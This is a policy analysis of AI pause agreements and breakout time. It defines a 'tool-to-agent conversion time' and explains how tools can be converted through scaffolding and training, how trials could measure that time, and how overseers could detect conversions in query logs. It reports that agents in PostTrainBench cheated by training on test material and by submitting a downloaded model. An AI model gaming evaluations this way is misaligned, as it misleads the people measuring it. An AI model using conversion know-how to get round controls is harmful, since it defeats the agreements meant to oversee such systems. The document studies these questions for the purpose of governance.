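The best-known proposal of 2026 does limit growth. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, sets out "Plan A", in which the US and China cooperate to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal at its most basic. According to Gan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

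Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in Plan A use tradable compute permits to cap growth at one doubling a year. If this held compute itself to one doubling a year, the pause in Gan's example could last roughly three years (own calculation, assuming a longer planned pause and the same starting catch-up time). That is much longer than 18.9 months but shorter than Plan A's five years. The comparison is rough because Gan freezes AI at an earlier stage, when it can automate machine learning engineering but can't yet match top scientists. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers still don't know how to make AI reliably do what people intend. A longer pause would need even tighter limits or better monitoring.

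A country could break out openly by seizing its declared data centers, or secretly by using hidden chips. The open route gets faster as the declared data centers grow. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, Plan A tries to prevent open breakout by placing each side's newest computers on territory the other side can reach. A country that broke the agreement could then lose the computers it needed to benefit from the breach.

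The secret route depends on chips outside the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the plan's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed, inspected data centers. The missing 1.5% is close to the share that the original follower in Gan's example uses for its own research, which is the equivalent of 1.7% of the leader's compute. A government that held most of the missing chips might therefore be able to run a similar program, if it could also learn from the leader's work. But its hidden stock wouldn't grow along with the licensed data centers, so its catch-up time wouldn't shrink for the reason Gan describes.

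Compute that accumulates during a pause is also a danger if the agreement collapses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this compute "dry tinder" because it could make AI progress faster and more dangerous once development resumes. The post argues that a badly managed pause can leave the world worse off than before, though it still considers a simple slowdown probably better than none.

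Destroying chips and chip factories would lengthen the AI breakout time further, but it would also make a successful breakout more valuable. A secret program with 100,000 chips might gain a large advantage if everyone else had given up their chips, but little if the world were full of licensed data centers. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* raises a related objection to a permanent pause, that the risk of someone secretly developing superintelligence grows the longer the pause lasts. Maximizing the breakout time is therefore not necessarily the safest policy.

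Some critics reject the idea of a pause altogether. Semafor reported in July that supporters of faster AI development dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. The argument for Plan A doesn't depend on catastrophe being inevitable, but accepting the drawbacks of any pause is justified only if the danger is substantial.

### Other countries and disputed evidence

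An agreement between two countries to pause AI development leaves everyone else free to continue it. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) asks whether the United States would have to stop investors from funding chip factories and AI laboratories abroad, and revoke researchers' passports to keep them from leaving. It also asks whether a global agreement would be needed to avoid these measures. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues for global coverage because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Each country outside an agreement has its own AI breakout time, and the shortest of these limits how long other countries can safely take to respond.

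Governments would also have to agree on what the evidence means. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan's methods for counting chips but points out that someone must still decide whether a discrepancy is an accounting error or part of a covert project. Gan's game leaves out this problem by assuming that every finding is true and public.

Even a short dispute over whether a violation occurred would use up much of the time, because it has the same effect as a delay in restarting. If establishing a violation took four months, as it might have under the Iran deal, the pause in Gan's example would hold only until about month four (calculated from Gan's equations).

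## Defining a tool-to-agent conversion time

A pause agreement limits how capable AI systems may become. Governments could instead allow very capable systems as long as they remain tools, which answer questions and leave any action to people. The protection this rule would offer depends on how quickly someone could turn a permitted tool into an agent. People have argued since at least 2012 about whether tools would stay tools, but nobody seems to have published a definition of this conversion time.

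### Whether tools stay tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, which describe each kind of system in two steps:

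- A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, then summarizes the result for the user.
- An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software and choose the tool version of the second. Advanced AI built this way could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. But the same separation makes conversion easy. If the software already works out the best action, someone only has to replace the instruction to display it with an instruction to carry it out.

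Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that a powerful planning tool would need much the same safety work as an agent, because people couldn't check its harder suggestions. If it recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, they would have to take the claim on trust. A person who carries out plans without understanding them adds little protection, so a tool might do some of an agent's harm without being converted into one. Yudkowsky also pointed out that much software already acts without human approval, from engine controls to high-frequency trading programs, because getting human advice is often more trouble than it is worth.

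A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same thing in everyday work. The administrator would first write a program that answered a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act on them with as little human input as possible.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions), Gwern Branwen argues that this pressure is general. One reason is speed. If a human accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast, however much the AI improves. The other is that agents should be better at thinking as well as acting, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside programs to use. An agent can also behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best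 tool. Branwen concedes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the typical assumption that a superintelligence would be a single rational agent, an idea first developed as an idealized model of human decision makers. It proposes that general intelligence could instead take the form of a comprehensive set of AI services. If this is possible, people could get most of what they want from AI without building one general agent, although some of the services might still act by themselves.

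Branwen's commercial prediction has held up well, since the leading AI companies now sell agents. Karnofsky was right that tools could be very useful, as chatbots showed before agents became common. Branwen also allowed that regulation might slow the adoption of agents, and an agreement would be that kind of regulation. Members of the agreement should still expect somebody to want to convert a tool into an agent, and they would need to know how long the conversion would take.

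### A definition that could be tested

The closest published account of a conversion is by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, who explain how someone could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent but don't estimate the time. The following definition is therefore a new construction, modeled on breakout time:

*Tool-to-agent conversion time is the shortest calendar time in which a stated actor, with stated staff, money and compute, and starting from a stated tool, could obtain a system that passes a stated test of agency with a stated probability.*

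Suppose a company has ten engineers, $1 million and 100 AI chips. It can send questions to a language model but doesn't have the model's weights. It wants a system that can finish at least 60 out of 100 unfamiliar computer tasks, each of which would take a skilled person half a day, with no human help after the first instruction. If the company needs five weeks to have a 50% chance of building such a system by its fastest method, the conversion time is five weeks. These numbers are only illustrative, but every term in the definition is necessary:

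| Term left out | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Shortest | The company could take two years by working slowly, which would make the tool look safer than it is. |
| Calendar time | Fifty weeks of labor could mean one engineer for a year or ten engineers for five weeks, which leaves other governments much less time to respond. |
| Actor | A company that already sells agents has software and experience that a newcomer lacks. |
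| Staff, money and compute | One estimate might assume a hobbyist with a laptop, and another a national laboratory. |
| Tool | "AI tool" covers both a route planner and a language model that can write software. |
| Test of agency | A program that sorts email and one that runs a company could both count as agents. |
| Probability | A 5% chance within three days and a 90% chance within three months could describe the same project. |

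Conversion time starts when the actor decides to convert the tool. Any software the actor wrote beforehand shortens it, just as earlier work on a bomb's other parts can shorten the time to a weapon.

The test is the hardest term to specify. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an AI agent by its "agentic loop", in which the system acts, observes the outcome and chooses what to do next. Chess engines and self-driving cars also meet that definition, so an agreement about dangerous AI would need a stricter test than the loop alone.

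*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, finds no consensus on what an agent is and treats agency as a matter of degree. Systems are more agentic if they pursue more complex goals, work in more complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly. For example, an AI that breaks into a computer network by itself is more agentic than a chatbot advising a human hacker. A usable test would have to set a level for each of these characteristics. It would also specify the tasks, the programs and accounts the system may use, any human help allowed, and the pass mark.

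The definition would also have to limit the resources the system may use during the test. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of ways to train and equip agents, reports that when outside programs respond quickly, smaller models can do better than larger ones within a fixed time because the smaller models can try more actions. When the programs are slow, larger models do better because they plan better. The same system could therefore pass with one time limit and fail with another.

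In the example, the pass mark of 60 out of 100 sets how reliable the finished system must be, while the 50% probability is the chance that the company builds it in time. A government planning for the worst could use a 10% chance instead, which would give a shorter conversion time for the same project.

Analysts should also compare any estimate with what the actor could do without the tool. If the company could get an equally good agent some other way in six weeks, the tool saves it only one week, and banning the tool would achieve little. This is already a practical problem in 2026, because anyone can use open-source scaffolding such as OpenClaw. If an agent that passes the test is already on sale, the conversion time is the time it takes to buy it. The measure becomes useful when an agreement has taken such agents off the market, or when the test is too hard for any agent on sale.

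### Four routes from tool to agent

The simplest way to turn a tool into an agent is to add scaffolding. This software gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions, asks what to do next, carries out the model's choice and includes the result in the next prompt, repeating until the task is finished. The model does the planning, while the scaffolding supplies the memory and the means to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the part that runs the loop a "harness". Engineers can add scaffolding without the model's weights, as long as they can keep sending it queries. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven kinds of scaffolding on one task and found that the choice can greatly affect the running cost.

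If the model loses track of long tasks or can't recover from mistakes, engineers can train it further with reinforcement learning. They give it many tasks that a program can grade, let it attempt them through scaffolding, and adjust the weights so that successful sequences of actions become more likely. They need access to the weights, or a provider willing to train the model for them.

Engineers can also use the tool to help build a separate agent. The tool could write code, design training tasks or produce worked examples for another model to imitate. Engineers could also keep the tool as an adviser and train only a small planner to decide what to ask it and what to do with the answers. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* cites AgentFlow, which achieved competitive results while training only a planner with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Withholding the tool's weights doesn't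 prevent this, because engineers need only the tool's answers.

Finally, the actor can ignore the tool and train an agent from scratch. This usually takes the most compute. The time it takes is an upper limit on the conversion time, because the actor can always choose this option.

The conversion time is the total for the fastest route:

conversion time = min(scaffolding, further training, separate agent, training anew)

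"Min" means the shortest of the four times, each of which is the time by which that route has the stated chance of success. The table gives illustrative times for one actor and two tests.

| Route | Access to the tool | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Queries | 2 weeks | Never passes |
| Further training | Weights | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Separate agent built with the tool's help | Queries | 20 weeks | 30 weeks |
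| Training anew | None | 40 weeks | 60 weeks |

An actor needs two weeks to pass the easier test, with or without the weights. The harder test takes 12 weeks with the weights and 30 without them. Withholding the weights therefore lengthens the conversion time only if scaffolding alone isn't enough to pass the test. A provider can still cut off a customer who seems to be building an agent, as long as it hasn't published the weights.

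An actor with enough money can try several routes at once. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of success by week four, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Together they give the actor a better than even chance, which neither does alone, so an estimate has to treat the combination as a route of its own.

### Three starting points

Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency in their 2025 paper: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A conversion has to supply whichever of these the tool lacks. Scaffolding can provide affordances by connecting a model to other programs, and a goal by repeating it in every query. General intelligence is much harder to add, because it comes from large and expensive training runs.

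If the test consists of general computer tasks, the conversion time would be about the same with or without a model that predicts protein structures. Such a model takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the shape into which the chain will probably fold. It can't read an instruction, write code or plan a purchase, so the actor would have to get nearly the whole agent from somewhere else. Engineers could put the model in a loop with software that changes the sequence slightly, runs the model again and keeps the change if the new shape is closer to the one they want. This would automate part of protein design, but the goal and the rule for choosing changes would be in the surrounding software. An existing agent could still use the model to do harm, but an agreement would need other rules for that.

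A general language model offered only for question answering may need very little work to become an agent. It has learned from text in which people pursue goals, and it can often write the commands an action requires. Bengio and colleagues note that a model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed. But if scaffolding puts a goal in the prompt, the output resembles what a person with that goal would write. Developers typically also train their models to follow instructions, which makes them more goal-directed before anyone adds scaffolding.

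CSET describes today's general-purpose agents as advanced language models with scaffolding. A company that restricts a model to question answering may therefore be making a product decision, and it may sell the same underlying model as an agent. Experiments are needed to measure how well such a model performs with only scaffolding added.

The third starting point is "Scientist AI", which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a system without goals of its own. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, the organization developing the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI* in which the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. Training rewards the Predictor for matching a fixed set of data, never for what happens after it gives an answer. The Predictor keeps no memory between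 queries.

These features don't prevent a conversion. Scaffolding can keep a record of events, list possible actions and ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal:

next action = the action *a* with the highest P(goal | record, *a*)

P is the probability the Predictor returns, given the record so far and the action under consideration. The scaffolding carries out the best action, adds the result to the record and queries the Predictor again. With 50 possible actions at each step, a 200-step task would take 10,000 queries. An ordinary language model could suggest the actions. The Predictor doesn't need a goal of its own, because the query contains one.

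In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that bad actors could turn the system into "an unguarded agent" by asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it the result of each action. They thought a user could also do this inadvertently.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor made dangerous by hidden goals. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor or the safety of agents built around one. Some planned uses involve such agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), scaffolding proposes installing a software patch, and the system checks the Predictor's estimates against safety thresholds before allowing the installation.

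A guardrail in the design withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm. This could lengthen the conversion time for someone who can only send queries, but someone with the weights could run the Predictor without the guardrail.

Scientist AI's design therefore protects mainly against agency that nobody intended. It doesn't by itself guarantee a long conversion time, and a Predictor good enough to guide scientific research might be nearly as easy to convert as a language model. Nobody can check this yet, because LawZero is still developing the system and the 2026 paper sets requirements for preparing the Predictor's training data but doesn't provide a finished method.

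### How far the comparison with uranium goes

A capable question-answering model resembles a stock of 60% enriched uranium, because the most expensive work is already done. Each of the main quantities in a breakout estimate has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Uranium | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Pass mark in the test of agency |
| Separative work still needed | Engineering and training still needed |
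| Centrifuge capacity | Staff and compute |
| Enriched stock | The existing tool |
| Weaponization | Giving the agent the accounts, money or equipment to do harm |

The comparison between the stock of enriched uranium and the tool fails because people can copy a model's weights. A country needs more uranium for each bomb, but an actor that has converted one copy of a model can run as many agents as its chips allow, so the time to one agent is also the time to many. Governments could limit the number of agents only by limiting compute.

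Copying also makes it harder to take a stock away. Iran could ship its uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what remained. If a company deletes its weights, inspectors can't easily tell whether it kept a copy on a few hard drives. The conversion method can also be copied. If someone publishes working scaffolding, everyone with the same tool can convert it in about the time it takes to install the software.

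The pass mark is a poor match for the significant quantity because no physical quantity fixes it. The IAEA's 25 kg is also a convention, but physics limits the range of reasonable values, since nobody could make a bomb from 25 grams. Agency comes in degrees, and a system that completes 60 tasks differs little from one that completes 59. In the illustrative table, the harder test raises the conversion time from two weeks to 12 weeks for the same actor with the same weights.

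Governments could follow the IAEA and set the pass mark at the level of agency where they can no longer rule out a particular harm, such as an AI breaking into a well-defended network without human help. That would give the number a purpose, but they would still have to agree on which harm to guard against and how much agency it requires.

Like AI breakout time, tool-to-agent conversion time has no equivalent of the SWU formula, and the remaining work can fall suddenly when someone finds a better method. The effect of adding capacity is also less predictable than in enrichment, where twice as many centrifuges do the work in half the time. Doubling the number of engineers rarely halves the length of a software project.

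Weaponization is hard to match to a step in AI because breakout time ends with bomb material, while conversion time ends with a working system. Conversion time is therefore closer to the time needed to build a weapon. An agent might still need money or laboratory equipment before it could do serious harm, but the scaffolding that completes the conversion may already give it internet access and accounts.

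One advantage of ending with a working system is that researchers can check an estimated conversion time by converting a tool under controlled conditions. Nobody would check Iran's breakout time this way, because it would mean enriching enough uranium for a bomb.

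## Measuring a tool-to-agent conversion time

No published experiment seems to have set out to measure a conversion time. In some that come close, researchers trained a model further or put new software around it, then tested how well it worked as an agent. But they usually recorded effort in training examples or chips, not in weeks. Many also began with a model that its developers had already trained for agent work, which makes conversion look easier than it would be from a genuine tool.

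### Adding scaffolding

Basic scaffolding takes very little code. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* builds a working agent in fewer than 350 lines. The program lets a language model call functions, small pieces of software that each do one job. In the demonstration, the agent reads a simulated thermometer and turns on the heat. The model had only about 20 billion weights and needed very explicit instructions. Without them, it replied that it couldn't control physical devices.

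Equally simple scaffolding can support serious work. The core of *mini-swe-agent*, a stripped-down version of a 2024 program called SWE-agent, is about 100 lines long. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solved more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that human reviewers checked to make sure they could be solved. To solve a problem, the system has to change the code so that it passes the problem's tests.

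Educated Guesswork points out that developers train current models to call functions in general, so the person writing the scaffolding only has to describe the new ones. Most of the conversion is done before that person starts, so writing the scaffolding in an afternoon doesn't mean that anyone could turn any tool into an agent that quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measured the effects of training and scaffolding separately. It ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server or repairing a broken one (METR, 2024). With the same basic scaffolding, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training (the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions) and 30% after it. METR then improved the scaffolding with more functions, better prompts and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that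 chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

METR also tried a version of Auto-GPT, a well-known agent program from 2023, which did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffolding with the same model. The 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training. Even so, the results suggest that agent training matters much more than elaborate scaffolding. What a permitted model has learned would therefore matter more to an agreement than whether a company sells it as a chatbot.

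### Adding training

If the model lacks agent training, an actor can supply some by fine-tuning it on recordings of a stronger agent at work. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78 recordings, which four doctoral students made while working with GPT-5. Fine-tuning on them raised the score of GLM-4.5, an openly available model, from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks. The score of the smaller GLM-4.5-Air rose from 17.0% to 34.3%.

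GLM-4.5 was already a fairly capable agent, so this experiment improved an existing agent rather than creating one. The test also has only ten tasks, and one of them closely matches the paper's example request, for a Gomoku game built in five stages. The number of recordings was a poor guide to their value. A different set of 10,000 examples raised GLM-4.5's score only to 47.8%, and sets of 7,610 and 260 examples lowered it.

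Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, came closer to converting a tool. They first trained a model to fix software bugs through a fixed routine, in which it only responds to prompts from ordinary software, first to locate the bug and then to write a correction and a test. They then fine-tuned it on 5,016 public recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent. Choosing its own steps, the model solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. It had solved 48.0% through the fixed routine with one correction and one test per problem.

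The researchers also tried the same fine-tuning on their original base model. With all 5,016 recordings, or about 400 million tokens (word fragments), it did only as well as the bug-fixing model did with about 100 recordings, or 8 million tokens. Learning to answer questions about bugs had therefore cut the agent data needed by a factor of 48. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found a similar but much smaller effect. Adding non-agent bug-fixing data to a model's agent data raised its score from 48.9% to 49.9%.

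The bug-fixing model wasn't a pure tool, however. An earlier stage of its training included 20 billion tokens of synthetic data showing reasoning and agent behavior, which the researchers repeated four times. Counting the repeats, this data made up over half of the stage's 150 billion tokens.

Later experiments started from other kinds of models. *SWE-Universe* (2026) continued training Qwen3-Next, which was already a strong agent, on recorded runs. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, fine-tuned an Nvidia model whose main training had included almost no agent data. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained another model, talkie, only on text from before 1931, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). A version called *talkie-1930-coder* was fine-tuned on recordings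 of agents fixing software.

| Starting model | Earlier agent data | Training added | SWE-bench Verified score afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Unclear, but its score was already 50.3% | 2,000 training steps | Over 61% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Almost none | 33 billion tokens | 57.1% |
| Kimi-Dev | Some | 5,016 recordings | 48.6% |
| talkie | None | 100,000 recordings | 4.5% |

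These scores are only roughly comparable because the models differ in size and talkie's score comes from 446 of the 500 problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that some of the tests reject correct solutions.

The Nvidia result is the most relevant to an agreement, because it shows that a model can become a capable agent even if its developer left agent data out of its main training. Tripling the fine-tuning to 100 billion tokens raised the score only to 59.7%. Adding a separate training stage before fine-tuning, with a small share of agent recordings, raised it to 63.5%. Singhal and colleagues say leading models now go through such a stage, so most models an agreement might permit as tools would probably have gone through it too.

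Fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 recordings couldn't make up for what it had never read about computers, though its small size may explain part of the low score. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a model with the same design and training compute but trained on modern text. Researchers could fine-tune both models on the same recordings to measure how much the missing knowledge matters.

Fine-tuning on Kimi-Dev's 5,016 recordings would take 100 H100 chips only a few hours per pass, assuming six calculations per weight for each token (own estimate). Collecting the recordings takes longer, but somebody else had already published these. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the published improvements they surveyed, which included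 scaffolding and fine-tuning, raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A limit on large training runs would therefore do little to slow a conversion.

### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing so far to a conversion trial, though it tested AI agents instead of human teams. Each agent got a small base model, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a preset test. The study used four base models and seven tests, had the leading agents try each combination three times, and logged time and costs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3% in nine hours and 20 minutes, for $4.62 plus the cost of the chip.

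Function calling is the test closest to agency. The base models averaged 1.5% on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 trained them to an average of 75.9%. Another agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version.

A high score on this test doesn't show that a model can act as an agent, because each question asks for one correct function call and the model never has to respond to a result or choose another step. Rank and colleagues also expect the early gains across their tests to be fairly easy, because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format.

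Results varied widely and depended on the time limit. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of about 41 points, so a single run would have been a poor guide to what it could do. Averaged over all the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours.

Some of the agents cheated. An AI judge flagged 23 cases of agents using test material in training, and 12 of those cases involved Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score. Another agent submitted a finished model it had downloaded. Human teams competing for a prize might be tempted to cheat too, so a conversion trial would need similar checks.

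### Choosing the pass mark

A conversion trial needs a threshold for how capable the finished agent must be. METR's time horizon is the most obvious unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds on half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4's horizon was three and a half minutes and GPT-5's was 214 minutes. A government could understand a limit of four hours much more easily than a score on an unfamiliar test.

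Organizers would have to fix the tasks and the method of calculation in advance. METR changed its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Without a fixed method, an unchanged system near the limit could pass one month and fail the next. METR's tasks are mainly about software, so an agreement covering fraud, for example, would need other tasks.

The bigger problem is that METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). An agreement that took today's agents off the market could still use a four-hour limit. One that restricted only stronger agents would need a limit above 16 hours, and nobody could reliably test whether a converted tool had crossed it. Testing at that level requires longer tasks,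 and timing each one takes a skilled person days.

### A trial with independent teams

Researchers already measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's safeguards, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily an agent. A trial of conversion time could work like this:

1. The organizers choose one tool and disclose any agent training it has had. They give teams the access a real violator would have, either to the weights or only to answers.
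2. They recruit independent teams with the same number of staff, the same budget and the same compute. The teams work on isolated systems and can't share methods.
3. They fix the test before the trial starts and keep it secret. Teams get separate practice tasks.
4. Each team logs its working hours, its compute, and any public software or AI assistance it uses.
5. Teams may submit a system at the end of any week, but only a few times in total. The organizers test each submission on fresh tasks.
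6. Some control teams try to build an equally good agent without the tool, to show how much the tool contributes.
7. The organizers report the share of teams that have passed by each date, and keep the working methods confidential.

The use of separate practice tasks follows METR's (2024) guidelines for testing a model, in which evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. The guidelines are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, which is close to what a conversion trial needs to measure.

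Limiting submissions makes teams less likely to pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 60 tasks out of 100, and a team's system completes 55% of such tasks on average. The team has about an 18% chance of passing on one attempt. With five attempts on fresh tasks, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 64%.

### Why the fastest team matters most

Suppose the organizers give 20 teams the same task and resources as the hypothetical company in the previous section. Each team has ten engineers, $1 million and 100 AI chips, and its system must complete at least 60 of 100 half-day computer tasks. The trial lasts 12 weeks. These numbers and the results in the table are invented.

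| End of week | Teams that have passed | Share of teams | Chance that at least one of ten similar groups would have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 10% | 65% |
| 4 | 3 | 15% | 80% |
| 6 | 6 | 30% | 97% |
| 8 | 10 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 14 | 70% | Over 99.9% |

Half the teams have passed by week eight, so the conversion time at 50% probability is eight weeks. At 10% probability, it is three weeks. Reporting the share of teams that have passed also keeps the six unsuccessful teams in the results. An average finishing time would have to leave them out because they never finished.

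Suppose other governments need six weeks to discover a conversion and stop it. Although the median time was eight weeks, 30% of the teams passed within six, so even a single violator would have a substantial chance of finishing before they could stop it.

The median is even more misleading if several groups might try. The last column treats each group as an independent attempt with the same chance of success as a team in the trial. For ten groups and six weeks, the calculation is:

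1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

At least one of the ten would therefore almost certainly finish before governments could respond. The chance of a success by week three would be better than even. One success could be enough, because the group could sell its agent or publish its method.

The fastest team may have been lucky or unusually skilled, though. The organizers could check by teaching that team's method to new teams in a second round. If nearly all of them pass within two weeks, two weeks is a realistic conversion time for anyone who learns the method. If they still take about eight weeks, the method probably wasn't the main reason for the first team's speed.

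The number of teams in a trial also affects the fastest time. If 5% of all such teams could finish within two weeks, a trial with five teams would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them. With 20 teams the chance is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. A fastest time of two weeks therefore means little unless the organizers also report how many teams took part.

### What a trial can't rule out

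A conversion trial gives only an upper limit on the shortest possible conversion time. If somebody converts a tool in two weeks, somebody else might still be able to do it in one. For breakout time, the SWU formula sets a minimum for a given plant.

In the example, no team passed in the first week. If 14% of such groups could actually finish in a week, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 20 teams did:

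0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The trial can't confidently rule out a one-week success rate as high as 14%. At that rate, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of ten outside groups finished within a week. Ruling out a 1% success rate with the same confidence would require about 300 teams to try and all fail, which would cost $300 million at $1 million per team. Even that larger trial would provide little evidence about groups with better engineers or more chips than the teams tested.

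The best response is to add a safety margin. METR's example protocol for testing AI models includes one to allow for later improvements, including by people who steal a model's weights. A government might treat a measured conversion time of three weeks as one week. The size of the margin is a matter of judgment, as it is for the margin proposed for AI breakout time.

A trial could overestimate conversion time because the teams start from nothing, while a real violator might have written its software before deciding to convert the tool. Organizers could allow for this by letting some teams bring their own software. A trial could also underestimate conversion time, because the teams don't have to hide what they are doing.

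### How quickly results go out of date

A trial's results might soon be out of date. In March 2026, the best agent in Rank and colleagues' experiments reached a weighted average of 23.2% across the seven tests. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0% with the same ten hours and one chip for each attempt. It is a team of AI agents designed for this kind of work, with a library of over 300 papers. But much of the progress came from better general-purpose agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's standard scaffolding, reached 36.2% overall and 94.4% on function calling.

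New public software can shorten conversion times too, even if the permitted tool stays the same. Yang and colleagues could use thousands of recordings somebody else had made, and a future violator could do the same. Every result should therefore include its date and a list of the public software and AI assistance available at the time.

In the example, each repeat of a trial with 20 human teams would cost $20 million. Automated trials are much cheaper. Rank and colleagues estimate that one agent's attempts at all 28 combinations cost up to about $840 for chips, plus less than $1,000 for the agent. A comparable test of conversion would cost more because it would need larger models and longer tasks, but organizers could probably still afford to run it every month. A sudden improvement in the agents' results would be a reason to repeat the trial with human teams.

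An agreement that restricted agents would also have to let the organizers keep using them, because a violator might have kept a copy of a powerful agent to help with the conversion. If the teams worked without one, their times could be much longer than the violator would need.

### When testers miss what a model can do

A slow result may only mean that the testers used a poor method. METR's trouble with Auto-GPT and the fine-tuning data that made GLM-4.5 worse are two examples. *TrainExplorer* reports a more extreme case in function calling. Small models trained by GPT-5.4 averaged 23.6% when GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's standard scaffolding, and 96.8% when it used AutoTrainess, a system that builds in human experts' knowledge of training. Testers who tried only the standard scaffolding would have badly underestimated what GPT-5.4 could do.

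Using several teams reduces this risk unless they all make the same mistake. In Rank and colleagues' experiments, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with worked examples, although it could use any method. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. *TrainExplorer* likewise found that agents tended to keep adjusting their first approach instead of trying a different one.

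Organizers could counter this by assigning some teams to each route (scaffolding, further training, or building a separate agent with the tool's help) and letting the rest choose for themselves. A prize for finishing early would give every team a reason to look for shortcuts. The tool's developer shouldn't run the trial, because a slow result could help keep its product on the permitted list.

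## Noticing a converted AI tool and responding in time

Breakout time helped governments because they could watch the enrichment plants and act before the uranium was ready. A conversion time could help in the same way only if somebody noticed the conversion and stopped it before the agent did serious harm. Whether anyone could do so depends mostly on who holds the tool's weights and whether the conversion requires training.

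### What an overseer could see

If a developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model, every query passes through the developer's servers. Scaffolding leaves a pattern in those queries because it repeatedly sends the goal with the result of the last action, often faster than anyone could type. A 200-step task takes about 200 queries if the model chooses one step at a time, and the method described earlier for converting LawZero's Predictor would take 10,000. An overseer with access to the logs could search for this pattern. Many AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for example to catch attempts to make biological weapons. But it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November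 2025.

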